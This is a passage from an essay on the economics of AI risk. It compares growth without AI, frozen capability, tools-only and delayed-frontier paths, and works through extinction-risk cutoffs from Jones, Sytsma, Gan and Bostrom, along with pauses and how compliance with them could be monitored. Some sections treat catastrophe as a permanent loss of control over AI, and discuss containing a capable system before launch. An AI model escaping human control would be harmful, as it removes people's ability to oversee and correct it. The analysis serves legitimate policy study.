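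Subtracting AI's contribution from growth probably understates how fast the economy would have grown without AI, because other industries would have used some of the money, electricians and electricity that went into data centres. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025, but he warned against concluding that the economy would otherwise have barely grown (Fortune, 2025). Without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and other industries would have grown more. Furman's very rough guess was that this might have made up about half of the difference. If the same was true in early 2026, growth without the AI spending would have been about 1.7%, rather than the 1.4% that subtraction gives.

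Official forecasts also include gains from people using AI. In its January update, CBO (2026) listed the adoption of generative AI among the things that support growth in 2027 and 2028, and it repeated the point in its full ten-year outlook in February. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) reports that, for the next decade, CBO adds 0.1 percentage points a year for AI to the growth of total factor productivity, which is the part of output growth that extra workers and machines don't explain. CBO has not published a figure for later years.

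Removing this boost changes the forecast only slightly. Dynan and colleagues calculate that 0.5 extra points of productivity growth a year would make GDP about 5% larger after ten years. Proportionally, CBO's 0.1 points would make it about 1% larger, so growth without the boost would be about 1.7% instead of 1.8%. The 1.7% still includes whatever part of CBO's investment forecast depends on data centres. CBO's forecast uses data only up to 3 December 2025, so it doesn't reflect what AI companies and their customers did in 2026. Newer forecasts will probably include more AI and be harder to use as a no-AI path. Older ones, such as the 2018 world forecast, include less AI but are out of date about everything else.

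If AI adds little for years, the problem matters less. Jones argues along these lines in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), an essay about "weak links", the tasks that hold back everything else when other tasks get faster. For example, today's desktop computers have 100 million times more transistors than the computers people could use in the 1970s, but their users are not 100 million times more productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reads the essay as a case that AI will have only a modest effect on total growth for at least a decade or two, even if it improves very quickly. Jones also thinks growth may well accelerate eventually.

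Dynan and colleagues also mention the possibility, which Jones raised, that AI will only make up for smaller gains from other technologies. In that case, growth without AI would be below 1.8%, but nobody can determine how far below, because we can't observe the 2020s without AI.

### How the growth rate changes the risk cutoff

The cutoffs below, which are new calculations from Jones's published formula, show how much this uncertainty matters. They keep γ at 2, the value of a life-year at 6 and the effective discount rate at 2%, and assume that AI does not improve health.

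| Growth per person without AI | Cutoff if AI brings a singularity | Cutoff if AI brings 10% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.3% | 12.2% |
| 1% | 9.5% | 7.3% |
| 2% (Jones) | 7.1% | 4.9% |
| 3% | 5.7% | 3.4% |

The first percentage point of growth changes the cutoff the most. In the singularity column, going from 0% to 1% growth lowers the cutoff by almost five points, while going from 2% to 3% lowers it by less than one and a half. The exact rate therefore matters little among people who already agree that growth without AI would be around 2%. If CBO's 1.8% and the administration's 3.0% were both per-person rates, they would give cutoffs of 7.5% and 5.7%. Removing CBO's AI boost would raise its cutoff only from 7.5% to 7.7%.

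With γ = 3, the singularity cutoff falls from 7.7% with no growth to 1.9% with 3% growth. With γ = 1.01, it falls only from 94% to 93%. If AI also halves the death rate, the γ = 2 cutoff falls from 36% with no growth to 29% with 3% growth, so the baseline growth rate still affects the cutoff, but much less than the assumption about medicine does.

The choice of country can matter more than the growth rate. For people who consume half the US average, the formula values a life-year at 2.5, as the last section showed. At 2% growth, their singularity cutoff is 14.3%, double the US figure, because they are further from the ceiling and have more to gain.

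The 0% row is too extreme to represent the Empty Planet, because nobody expects growth to stop tomorrow. With the growth paths from the invented research example, the same welfare sum gives a singularity cutoff of about 9.4% if the number of researchers stays constant and about 10% if it shrinks by 1% a year. The two are close because an effective discount rate of 2% gives little weight to the distant decades in which the paths differ most. If growth holds at 2% for 50 years and then stops, the cutoff is 8.1%, compared with 7.1% if growth never stops. A lower birth rate also raises the effective discount rate directly, so a half-point drop would raise the cutoff from 7.1% to 7.9% even with no change in growth.

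A more patient planner should care a great deal about late stagnation. At an effective discount rate of 0.5%, the cutoff is 2.9% if growth stays at 2% forever and 6.1% if it stops after 50 years. Jones's cutoff for a singularity falls towards zero as the planner becomes more patient, because the economy would reach the ceiling anyway without AI. That result no longer holds if population decline stops growth well short of the ceiling, and even a very patient planner would then take some risk to escape stagnation.

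### Growth after the AI is switched off

Growth outside AI also changes Jones's first model, in which society chooses how long to run a dangerous AI. Houlden adds 2% growth after the AI is switched off and spreads the risk and growth from AI over time, whereas Jones has both arrive on the first day.

The best running time changes most when γ = 1.01, AI growth is 10% a year and the extinction risk is 1% a year. It falls from 37 years to 15, which cuts the total chance of extinction from about 31% to 14%. With the same growth and risk but γ of 2 or 3, Jones's planner would run the AI for a few years, while Houlden's would never switch it on.

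The calculation is simple under log utility, which is close to the γ = 1.01 case. Jones's planner stops when the value of a life-year, v(c), reaches g/δ, which is 10 here. With ordinary growth g₀ available after the AI is off, and a discount rate of ρ, the rule becomes:

v(c) + g₀/ρ = (g − g₀)/δ

The right-hand side drops from 10 to 8, because AI adds 8 points of growth to the 2 that people would have had without it. The left-hand side rises, because extinction also destroys that ordinary growth. At a discount rate of 5%, this adds 0.4 to the left-hand side, so the planner stops when v(c) reaches 7.6. That takes 16 years. The same calculation with γ = 1.01 gives Houlden's figure of 15 years.

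Houlden found that ordinary growth of 2% a year matters much less when AI brings growth of 30% a year. At a 5% discount rate and 1% risk, including ordinary growth shortens the best running time for the AI from about 68 years to 62 with γ = 1.01, and from 5 years to just under 4 with γ = 2. Where AI growth is 10% and the risk is 2% a year, the planner never uses the AI, with or without ordinary growth.

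Jones's running time didn't depend on the discount rate, but it does when the baseline includes ordinary growth. Under log utility, with 10% AI growth and 1% risk, the best running time is 16 years at a discount rate of 5%, 10 years at 2%, and zero at 1%. It is zero at 1% because a planner that patient values the growth available without AI too much to risk it.

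## What would slower AI look like, as opposed to no AI?

Jones mostly compares transformative AI with never having it. The proposals for caution in this section would only slow or pause the development of stronger AI, and people could keep using the AI that exists. A modeller who compares these proposals with a future without AI will probably overstate what people lose.

Four paths come up in the debate:

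- *No AI*: nobody builds transformative AI, and people also give up the AI they already use.
- *Frozen capability*: nobody builds stronger AI, but existing AI keeps spreading through the economy.
- *Tools only*: people may use AI to help with their work, but not *agents*, which are AI systems that carry out work by themselves.
- *Delayed frontier*: stronger AI still arrives, a set number of months or years late. (The frontier is the most capable AI at a given time.)

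| Path | Growth | Computing power | Price of using AI | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | About 2% a year, or a little less | AI chips lose most of their use | Irrelevant | Have to give up AI too |
| Frozen capability | Disputed: about 2% to more than 5% | Can keep growing, to run existing models | Keeps falling, perhaps more slowly | Catch up with the frozen level, then have to stop |
| Tools only | Slightly faster than with no AI | Grows, but with less reason to invest | Keeps falling | Pull ahead if they allow agents |
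| Delayed frontier | As fast as with AI, but later | Keeps growing during the delay | Keeps falling | Close the gap during the delay |

The no-AI path is the simplest to model but probably no longer available. Anyone can download and run the open-weight models that companies have released, and nobody can recall the copies. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. If every government banned AI tomorrow, people could still run something like last year's best models at home. For a choice made in late 2026, the lowest realistic baseline is therefore close to frozen capability.

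### Tools or agents

The most detailed estimate of the tools-only path comes from RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), which simulates two versions of an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI makes people more productive but never replaces them. In "Agent World", AI agents can do any job that people do, and companies can add more agents by buying more computing power.

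Both worlds use the kind of growth model described in the last section, in which growth depends on the number of researchers. An AI tool makes each human researcher as productive as 1.1 to 1.9 researchers without one. This raises research effort once, and afterwards it can grow only as fast as the number of human researchers. In Agent World, AI researchers add to the human ones:

research effort = human researchers + ψ × AI researchers

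Here ψ (psi) is the number of human researchers that one AI researcher can match, between 1 and 20. The number of AI agents rises with the stock of AI computing power, so population no longer limits research. That stock grows as society invests in chips and their price falls by 15% a year.

Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, each time drawing the uncertain numbers at random from a range.

| World | Average growth per year | Median growth per year | Average size of economy in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
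|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World and is 3.55 times as large by 2045, on average. (Sytsma rounds this to "three times" in one place and "nearly four times" in another.) But a steady gap of 3.8 points would make it only 2.1 times as large after 20 years, because growth of 5.8% would multiply Agent World by 3.1 and growth of 2.0% would multiply Tool World by 1.5.

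Both averages can be right because growth compounds. In some runs, Agent World ends up at least hundreds of times larger than Tool World, and a few such runs raise the average size far more than the average growth rate. If Agent World is twice as large in nine runs out of ten and 20 times as large in the tenth, the average is 3.8, although the typical answer is two. Sytsma's median gap of 2.6 points a year compounds to about 1.7 times over 20 years, which is a better guide to the typical run than 3.55.

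The extreme runs also matter less if people gain little from becoming very rich. Sytsma estimates that Tool World's other benefits, such as safety, would have to be worth 2.8 times current annual GDP to make up for the output lost by 2045, if the planner has little aversion to risk. For a very risk-averse planner, the figure is 1.2 times GDP, or about $32 trillion for the United States.

These sums are small compared with the value of 340 million American lives, which is $3,400 trillion at $10 million each. The gains from agents would therefore justify an extinction risk of only about 1% to 2%. If the gap in growth continued after 2045, Sytsma's range would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP, which would justify a risk of about 2% to 6%. Jones's cutoffs for faster growth without health benefits are similar when utility is bounded.

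Agent World is close to a best case. Sytsma assumes that agents are safe and can fully replace human workers, and that the economy adjusts without disruption. The result depends most on how many agents a given amount of computing power can support. Sytsma calls the evidence for this number "highly speculative" and varies it a thousandfold. Tool World is slower almost by definition, because the number of people limits its growth.

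A rule that allowed AI agents in offices and factories but kept them out of research could give up most of the extra growth from agents. In runs where agents make up less than a quarter of researchers, growth is only slightly faster than in Tool World. Where they make up at least 90%, it is more than 15 percentage points a year faster by 2045, even on the lowest of Sytsma's figures.

Governments would also struggle to separate tools from agents. The same model can answer a question or carry out a week's work, depending on the software around it. In 2025, Sytsma described Tool World as a continuation of existing trends, but companies have since built a lot of capacity for agents. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, as of November 2026. Restricting AI to tools now would take away agents that many companies already use.

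### What frozen capability is worth

Some opponents of a pause argue that stopping AI would shut off nearly all growth. They expect AI that can replace human workers to raise growth about tenfold, after which AI would account for nearly all technological progress. On this view, pausing AI today is like pausing electricity in 1880, which would have held back most other technologies.

One reply is that even if AI stopped improving at 2027 levels, people would keep finding new uses for it. On this view, growth would still rise well above 5% a year as companies adapted AI to robots and other products.

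How much extinction risk a planner would accept depends heavily on whether the alternative is no AI or AI frozen at its current level. Suppose growth had reached 10% a year and AI accounted for nine of the ten points. Stopping all AI would leave growth of 1%. With that baseline, γ = 2 and an effective discount rate of 2%, Jones's formula gives a cutoff of 9.5%, the highest risk the planner would accept for a singularity. If AI were instead frozen, and the economy grew by 5% a year for 20 years and by 2% after that, the cutoff would be 4.8%. The planner would accept about half as much risk, only because of what existing AI could do.

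Part of the disagreement is about what a slowdown would stop. A freeze on training stronger models would leave existing AI in use. If an existing system can do research, the laboratory that runs it can buy more chips and have it do more research, even if the system never improves.

Sytsma's Agent World resembles a world with frozen capability. In each run, an agent's productivity stays the same for all 20 years, and the extra growth comes from more agents and the ideas they produce. The model's average growth of 5.8% suggests growth above 5% is possible under a freeze, provided the frozen AI can already do a whole person's job and companies can keep buying chips. If the frozen AI can only assist people, the same model gives 2.0% growth.

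Current evidence is closer to the second case, at least for demanding office work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees. But further progress before a freeze in 2027 might bring AI up to that standard.

Another way to test the 5% forecast is to ask how much existing AI would have to raise output. After 20 years, an economy growing by 5% a year is about 80% larger than one growing by 2%, so existing AI would have to raise output by about 80% without getting any smarter. If it could raise output by only 10% over 20 years, it would add about half a percentage point to annual growth.

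Much of the dispute is about robots. People who expect fast growth under a freeze think that robots could do at least 10% of today's manual work by 2030. Sceptics are confident that they won't, with or without a pause. They also point out that many proposals would limit the supply of AI chips, which companies use to train robots as well as language models. Such limits would slow robots less than language models, because robot makers are shorter of data than of chips, but they would still have some effect because some of that data comes from simulations that need a lot of computing power. An economy with "frozen capability" could therefore look quite different depending on whether governments restrict the training of stronger models or the supply of chips.

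Slow adoption limits how much existing AI can add to growth in any one year, which counts against the 5% forecast. But it also means much of the benefit of existing AI is still to come, so people would lose less in the next few years from a freeze on stronger models. Sytsma notes that businesses have taken up AI unevenly, which fits the small boost CBO expects from it.

### Would AI keep getting cheaper?

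Price affects how widely existing AI is used. An assistant that costs $100 a task might be worth using for legal work but not for answering customers' emails.

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of reaching a given score on five tests covering mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year for the models that offered the best performance for their price between April 2024 and November 2025. They attribute about 3-fold a year to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition.

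Some of this would continue under a freeze. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals from a forecasting group, accepts that engineers would still find cheaper ways to run existing models during a pause. Chips would also keep improving unless governments restricted them.

But many of the savings came from new models. According to Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for about four hundredths of a cent. This 750-fold fall is an extreme example, since the average rate would give about 47-fold over 18 months, and it depended on OpenAI training a new model. Such savings would continue under a freeze that let companies train small, cheap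 models up to the permitted level, but not under a ban on all training.

Prices may also fall more slowly as a capability gets older. Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their scores on a science test. The price of the highest-scoring group fell 31-fold a year, while the price of the lowest-scoring group fell only 1.7-fold. Under a long freeze, today's best models would become old technology, and their prices might start to fall more slowly, as those of the weaker models did.

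How fast prices fall could have a large effect on adoption. After three years, a task that costs $100 today would cost 10 cents if prices fell 10-fold a year, about $4 if they fell 3-fold, and about $20 if they fell 1.7-fold. Two modellers who agree on how capable the frozen AI is could therefore still disagree about how many people would use it, because they assume different price declines.

### Delaying the frontier

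The delayed frontier has the most detailed model of the four. Gan compares a laboratory's full-speed path with slower ones. The laboratory starts with AI that can do all of its software engineering. At full speed, it reaches AI that beats top human experts at virtually every task 18 months later. It allocates half of its computing power to research on stronger AI, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

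Gan compares six rules, based mainly on the AI Futures Project's proposals:

| Rule | What the laboratory has to do |
|---|---|
| Pause, customers only | Stop all research and use every chip to serve customers |
| Pause with safety research | Stop research on stronger AI and move those chips to safety research |
| Compute floors | Reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research, such as 70% and 25% |
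| Safety floor | Move some chips from customers to safety research, and leave research on stronger AI alone |
| Model lag | Use only older models, such as those from nine months ago, to help with AI research |
| Risk ceiling | Keep the monthly chance of a catastrophe, as judged by outside assessors, below a limit such as 1% |

A pause in which every chip serves customers is a temporary version of frozen capability. Customers would benefit at first, because their share of the computing power would rise from 45% to 100%. In Gan's model, the value of the service rises with the square root of its computing power, so that value would immediately go up by about 49%. By the same formulas, customers would be better off than at full speed for about 13 months. After that, they would lose more from missing better models than they gained from the extra chips.

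Most of the rules fix the length of the delay and leave the risk uncertain, because nobody knows how much safety research achieves. Gan's risk ceiling fixes the risk and leaves the delay uncertain. The ceiling delays AI by a year if safety research is as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgments imply, by 25 months if it is half as productive, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A modeller who represents the ceiling as a one-year delay is therefore assuming that those judgments are right about safety research.

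Slowing down can even increase the danger. If safety research achieved nothing, the compute floors would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points and the model lag by 16.8, because the laboratory would spend longer with dangerous systems.

In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learned anything during it. This is because the model assumes that computing power doubles every six months, even during a pause. When the pause ended, the laboratory would have four times as many chips and could move faster through the most dangerous stages. A pause that began after about month 13 would raise the risk, because the laboratory would be waiting with a more dangerous system. Gan warns that the early pause could also raise the risk if faster progress is itself more dangerous. The AI Futures Project similarly worries that if an international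 agreement collapsed, a large stock of idle chips could lead to very rapid progress.

Growing computing power also reduces what a laboratory gives up by being cautious. After a year of waiting, the laboratory can repeat its original research schedule with 12.5% of its chips instead of 50%. Gan uses this growth in a policy that puts all computing power into safety research for up to a year and then resumes development on the old schedule. The table shows two versions of the policy.

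| | Strict version | Cheapest version |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research before development resumes | 12 months | 7.5 months |
| Customers' share of computing power while development continues | None | 39% |
| Loss of services over five years | 13% | 4.1% |
| Loss of services over two years | All | About half |
| Chance of catastrophe (75% at full speed) | 8% if safety research is 69% as productive as expected, 2% if it is as productive as expected | 8% if safety research is as productive as expected |

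The strict version still meets its guarantees even if safety research is about 30% less productive than expected, but this protection means losing an additional nine points of services.

The five-year losses look small because of the same assumption about computing power. If it doubles every six months, a laboratory has about 1,000 times as much after five years. Most of the five-year value comes near the end, when the delay is over, so losing all the value from the first two years reduces the total by only about 7%.

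Computing capacity may grow more slowly than the 4-fold a year in Gan's scenario. Epoch AI found that it grew 2.6-fold in a year, although Anthropic's spending on computing has been rising 4-fold. With 2.6-fold growth and the same 18-month schedule, Gan's formulas give a loss of about 20% for the strict version, instead of 13%. If computing power doubled only every two years, the loss would be about 33%. A rule could itself cause such a slowdown, since a laboratory that can't train stronger models has less reason to buy chips.

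Sytsma's estimate for a different kind of delay is larger, at about 60% of a year's GDP for each year that self-replicating agents come later. But it covers the whole economy and does not account for safety.

### Rivals and enforcement

A delay lasts only as long as other developers also wait, or stay behind. The leading companies are close together. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares models using ratings based on people's votes for the better of two answers. In March 2026, Anthropic scored 1,503, OpenAI scored 1,481, and two Chinese companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek, scored 1,449 and 1,424. If the ratings work as they do in chess, voters would choose Anthropic's answer over Alibaba's about 58% of the time. The votes reflect performance on everyday questions more than on difficult research, so they may understate the gap.

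Rivals are further behind in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and would have less to copy.

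*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) builds this into a model of two countries. The follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. A leader that slows down alone can make the world less safe. In Gan's example, the risk ceiling and the model lag lower the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raise the chance that one happens at all. Both rules slow the leader most in the later stages, when systems are very capable and the follower can catch up.

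If both countries agree to pause, each must be able to spot the other cheating in time to respond. Growth in computing power reduces the losses from pausing, but it also makes this harder, because a country that secretly restarts can advance faster with more chips. After two years of a joint pause, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to under six. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worthwhile for both countries after about 19 months, or 32 months if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement fails from the start. The countries' payoffs and monitoring costs are invented, so these dates are only illustrative. Still, assuming a ten-year joint pause as the baseline requires some reason to think that monitoring will keep improving.

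Governments have not yet built much of what they would need. In 2026, IFP, a US think tank, recommended that the US government use its talks with China to prepare ways of checking compliance. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could slow its own companies with little preparation, but that a hurried international agreement might require each country to shut down most of its AI chips for a time.

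A path nobody can enforce is a poor baseline because the planner can't choose it. In the first section's example, the AI future is worth 100 and the future without AI is worth 70, so the cutoff is 30%. Suppose a ban has only a 50% chance of holding, and if it fails, a rival would build AI with a 50% chance of extinction. The future after a ban is then worth 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 50 = 60, which raises the cutoff to 40%. If the rival's AI carried only a 10% risk, the future after a ban would be worth 80 and the cutoff would fall to 20%.

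If the rival's AI is exactly as dangerous as the planner's own, the cutoff stays at 30% no matter how likely the ban is to fail. A failed ban then leads to the same gamble the planner could have taken at home, so only the cases where the ban holds affect the choice. Weak enforcement therefore strengthens the case for going ahead only if the rival's AI would be more dangerous.

If the ban is certain to fail, the cutoff equals the rival's risk. Growth, medicine and population without AI no longer affect the decision, because that future never happens. For a country acting alone, the AI Futures Project's estimate suggests that a baseline should assume a delay of at most about a year.

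## Is the AI that caution forgoes lost for ever or only delayed?

A planner who goes ahead with dangerous AI today puts the whole future at risk, whatever the alternative. But the gain from going ahead depends on the alternative. If people would otherwise never get transformative AI, the gain is everything that AI would ever add. If they would otherwise get it in ten years, the gain is only having it ten years sooner, so a risk worth taking in the first case can be far too high in the second.

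Jones's published cutoffs for acceptable extinction risk all compare having AI with never having it. Applying the same formulas to a delay gives a much lower acceptable risk.

### What a delay costs in Jones's model

Suppose people live on Jones's baseline for D years, with 2% growth and 1% mortality, and then get the future with AI. Welfare on this path is

W(D) = welfare from D years of the baseline + e^(−rD) × U(AI)

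Here r is the baseline's effective discount rate of 2%, so an AI future that starts in ten years is worth 82% of one that starts today. If we assume for now that the delayed AI is perfectly safe, the highest risk worth taking to have AI immediately is 1 − W(D)/U(AI).

The arithmetic is easy for a singularity with γ = 2 and no health benefits. The ceiling on utility is 7 and people today are at 6, so a year without AI costs each person one unit of utility at first. Growth closes the gap by 2% a year and the planner discounts by another 2%, so the gap in year t counts for e^(−0.04t). Adding up the years gives the total loss:

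- AI never arrives: 1/0.04 = 25
- AI arrives ten years late: 25 × (1 − e^(−0.4)) = 8.2
- AI arrives one year late: 25 × (1 − e^(−0.04)) = 0.98

The singularity is worth 350 in total, so the cutoffs are 7.1%, 2.4% and 0.3%.

A delay loses more value if AI also halves the death rate. The AI future is then worth 467. The delayed path is worth 437, of which 55 comes from ten years on the baseline and 382 from an AI future starting in year ten. This gives a cutoff of 6.3%.

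The table gives the highest risk worth taking now in several cases. The "never" column matches Jones's published results, and the other figures are new calculations from Jones's formula.

| Case (all with a singularity) | AI never | 50 years late | 10 years late | 1 year late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 2, same death rate | 7.1% | 6.2% | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| γ = 2, half the death rate | 30.4% | 20.4% | 6.3% | 0.7% |
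| γ = 1.01, same death rate | 93.4% | 59.4% | 17.1% | 1.9% |
| γ = 2, half the death rate, very patient planner | 91.2% | 22.1% | 4.9% | 0.5% |

The lowest median risk that Gan reports from surveys of AI researchers is 5%. In the second row, someone with that estimate would accept the risk if the alternative were no AI, or safe AI in ten years, but should refuse it if a one-year delay would make the AI safe.

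The last row starts from Jones's 91% cutoff, which depends on AI making the population grow half a percentage point faster for ever. A ten-year delay gives up only ten years of that extra growth and leaves the population about 5% smaller at every later date than it would be without the delay. Avoiding the delay therefore justifies a risk of only about 5%.

### When the delayed AI is still dangerous

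Ten years of safety research might not remove all the danger. If some risk remains when the AI finally arrives, the rule becomes:

highest risk worth taking now = cutoff for a safe delay + e^(−rD) × remaining risk

If AI would halve the death rate and a 5% risk would remain after ten years, the highest acceptable risk now is 6.3% + 0.82 × 5%, or 10.4%. The remaining risk is multiplied by 0.82 because people would have had ten more years of life before facing it, and because the planner discounts the future. Waiting is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by at least 5.4 percentage points. If AI brings wealth but no health benefits, the highest acceptable risk now is 6.4%, and a cut of 1.4 points is enough.

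A planner who waits can also still reject AI later. After ten years of ordinary growth, people would be richer and would turn down a singularity that offered no health benefits and carried a risk above 5.8%. If the planner expects the risk to stay above that level, waiting amounts to never adopting AI, and today's cutoff goes back up to 7.1%.

The same rule shows how quickly safety has to improve for waiting to be worthwhile. If the extinction risk is 10% now and AI would halve the death rate, another year of waiting must lower the risk by more than about half a percentage point. If the risk is 5% and AI would bring no health benefits, a reduction of about 0.2 points is enough.

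Safety research would reduce risk much faster than those rates if Gan's main scenario is right. In that scenario, a one-month pause at the start, with no extra safety research, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%. By Jones's formula, a month's delay does as much harm as adding 0.06 percentage points of risk, even if AI would halve the death rate. If the risk without a pause were 5% instead of 75%, and safety research were just as productive, the first month would still remove about 0.4 points. But nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and Gan's catastrophe is a permanent loss of control over AI, which might not kill everyone.

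### Now or never: Bostrom's 97%

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* first compares developing superintelligence with never having it, and then allows for delay. The 97% cutoff for people alive today comes from the first model. That model assumes the average person would live another 40 years without superintelligence, which is roughly the gap between life expectancy at birth (about 73 years worldwide) and the median age (a little over 30).

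The 1,400 years with superintelligence assume a yearly chance of dying of about 0.07%, that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. Launching today with a probability x of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%. The cutoff depends on how much life the AI adds. If medicine only raised the remaining years of life from 40 to 60, the cutoff would be 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, it would be 67%.

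### How long to wait

In the second model, people choose the launch date, and the risk falls every year they wait. But about 2.5% of the people alive today die during each year of waiting. An earlier timing model by Binder makes a similar comparison, with background risk in place of ordinary deaths.

If m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after it (1/1,400) and s the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk, then Bostrom's formula implies a simple rule. People should launch as soon as the risk is no higher than

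(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s)

The answer is 97%, as in the first model, only if safety work achieves nothing, so that s is zero. The table gives the answers from Bostrom's formula when s is greater than zero.

| Yearly fall in risk | Highest risk at which to launch immediately | Best wait if risk starts at 20% | Best wait if risk starts at 50% | Best wait if risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
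| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 8.8 years | 18.0 years |
| 10% | 19% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 20% | 10% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The falls are proportional, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 50% down to 45% in the first year.

If the starting risk is 50%, people in the first model should launch today, because a 50% chance of living 1,400 years gives them a life expectancy of 700 years, compared with 40 if they never launch. In the second model, if the risk falls by 20% a year, they should wait about seven years. By then the risk is 10%, and life expectancy is about 1,060 years, allowing for the people who die during the wait. Launching today is still far better than never launching, but much worse than waiting.

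The best delay is longest when safety improves at a moderate pace. If safety improves very fast, most of the danger is gone after a year or two. If it hardly improves at all, people die while they wait and the risk barely falls. Bostrom concludes that the best delay is typically under ten years unless the starting risk is very high and progress is slow.

Suppose again that a delay would make AI perfectly safe. People alive today in Bostrom's model should then accept a 21% risk now to avoid a ten-year delay, and a 2.4% risk to avoid a one-year delay. These risks are more than three times those Jones's planner accepts when AI halves the death rate. In Bostrom's model, people who die during the delay lose about 1,400 years each, and the lives of people born later do not offset that loss.

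Bostrom then varies the assumptions. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 5% a year, discounting future years by 3% raises the best wait from about 9 years to 15, because distant centuries of life count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best wait drops to about 6 years, because each year of waiting now means giving up a better life as well as a longer one. Bostrom also accounts for risk aversion, since few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die immediately. In that version each extra year of life is worth less than the one before, and the best waits grow longer.

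### A short pause at the end

Safety work may not progress at a steady rate. Bostrom expects moderate progress until a sufficiently capable system exists, because researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have the real system, they can test it directly and use it to help with the work. He assumes that progress is then very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about another year, moderate again for a few years and very slow after that.

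Under these assumptions, people should usually pause for a few months or years after the system exists before launching it at full scale. If they can also control how quickly they build it, they should often speed up. Bostrom's slogan for this policy is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case where the system would normally be ready in five years, the best launch date is 1.3 years from now.

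Bostrom adds a simple test, which more dangerous systems fail more often. The best policy is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to keep working on it if it keeps failing, rather than to fix a launch date in advance. When the system turns out not to be very dangerous, this typically means launching within a year or two.

Gan finds a weaker case for a late pause. In his model, a 12-month pause in which the laboratory moves its research chips to safety work does the most good at the start of the 18-month takeoff, when it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. That remains the best starting date even if the productivity of safety research triples over the period, although rising productivity is Bostrom's main reason for waiting. A late pause is clearly better only if half of what researchers learn early also becomes useless for later systems. The best pause then starts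 in the tenth month and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the beginning.

In Bostrom's model, a system can't cause a catastrophe until people launch it, so researchers can take their time once they have it. In Gan's, a capable system is dangerous while it is running, even before launch and even if the laboratory has stopped developing stronger ones. In that model, with the usual amount of safety research, a pause that begins after about month 16 makes things worse. Bostrom's late pause therefore depends on researchers being able to contain the system while they study it.

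### If future people count

More than twenty years earlier, Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, had reached a very different conclusion about delay. He calculated that if ten billion people could live around each of the ten trillion stars in our local supercluster of galaxies, every second of delay in settling it would forgo more than ten trillion lives.

Bostrom concluded that this argument favours safety, although it seems to favour speed overwhelmingly. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. By his estimate, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Ten million years is 1% of a billion years, so raising the chance of having the billion years by one percentage point makes up for losing the first 10 million.

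Jones's planner also becomes more cautious as the discount rate falls. In the case without health benefits, a planner with an effective rate of 0.5% would accept a risk of only 0.6% now to avoid a ten-year delay, compared with 2.4% at the usual rate of 2%. At a rate of zero, the planner would accept no risk, and a one-percentage-point cut in risk could justify an extremely long delay even if humans never settled space.

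The 2003 paper also had a section on people who count only those already alive. Bostrom wrote that they want to live to see humanity survive and prosper, so they have to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe, and this should lead them to emphasise speed. The 2026 paper puts numbers on that section. The two papers give different advice mainly because they count different people.

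*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* argues that we can reliably predict only short-term consequences, and that we should be very reluctant to impose large, concrete harms on living people for speculative benefits billions of years away. This is a good reason to doubt calculations about the far future, but it doesn't show that launching now is best for the living, because extinction within a few years would be a short-term consequence too. In Bostrom's 2026 model, which leaves out future generations, waiting is still best when the risk is high and falling. To justify launching now at a high risk, a sceptic would need to doubt that waiting makes AI safer.

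### Does the 2026 paper argue for haste?

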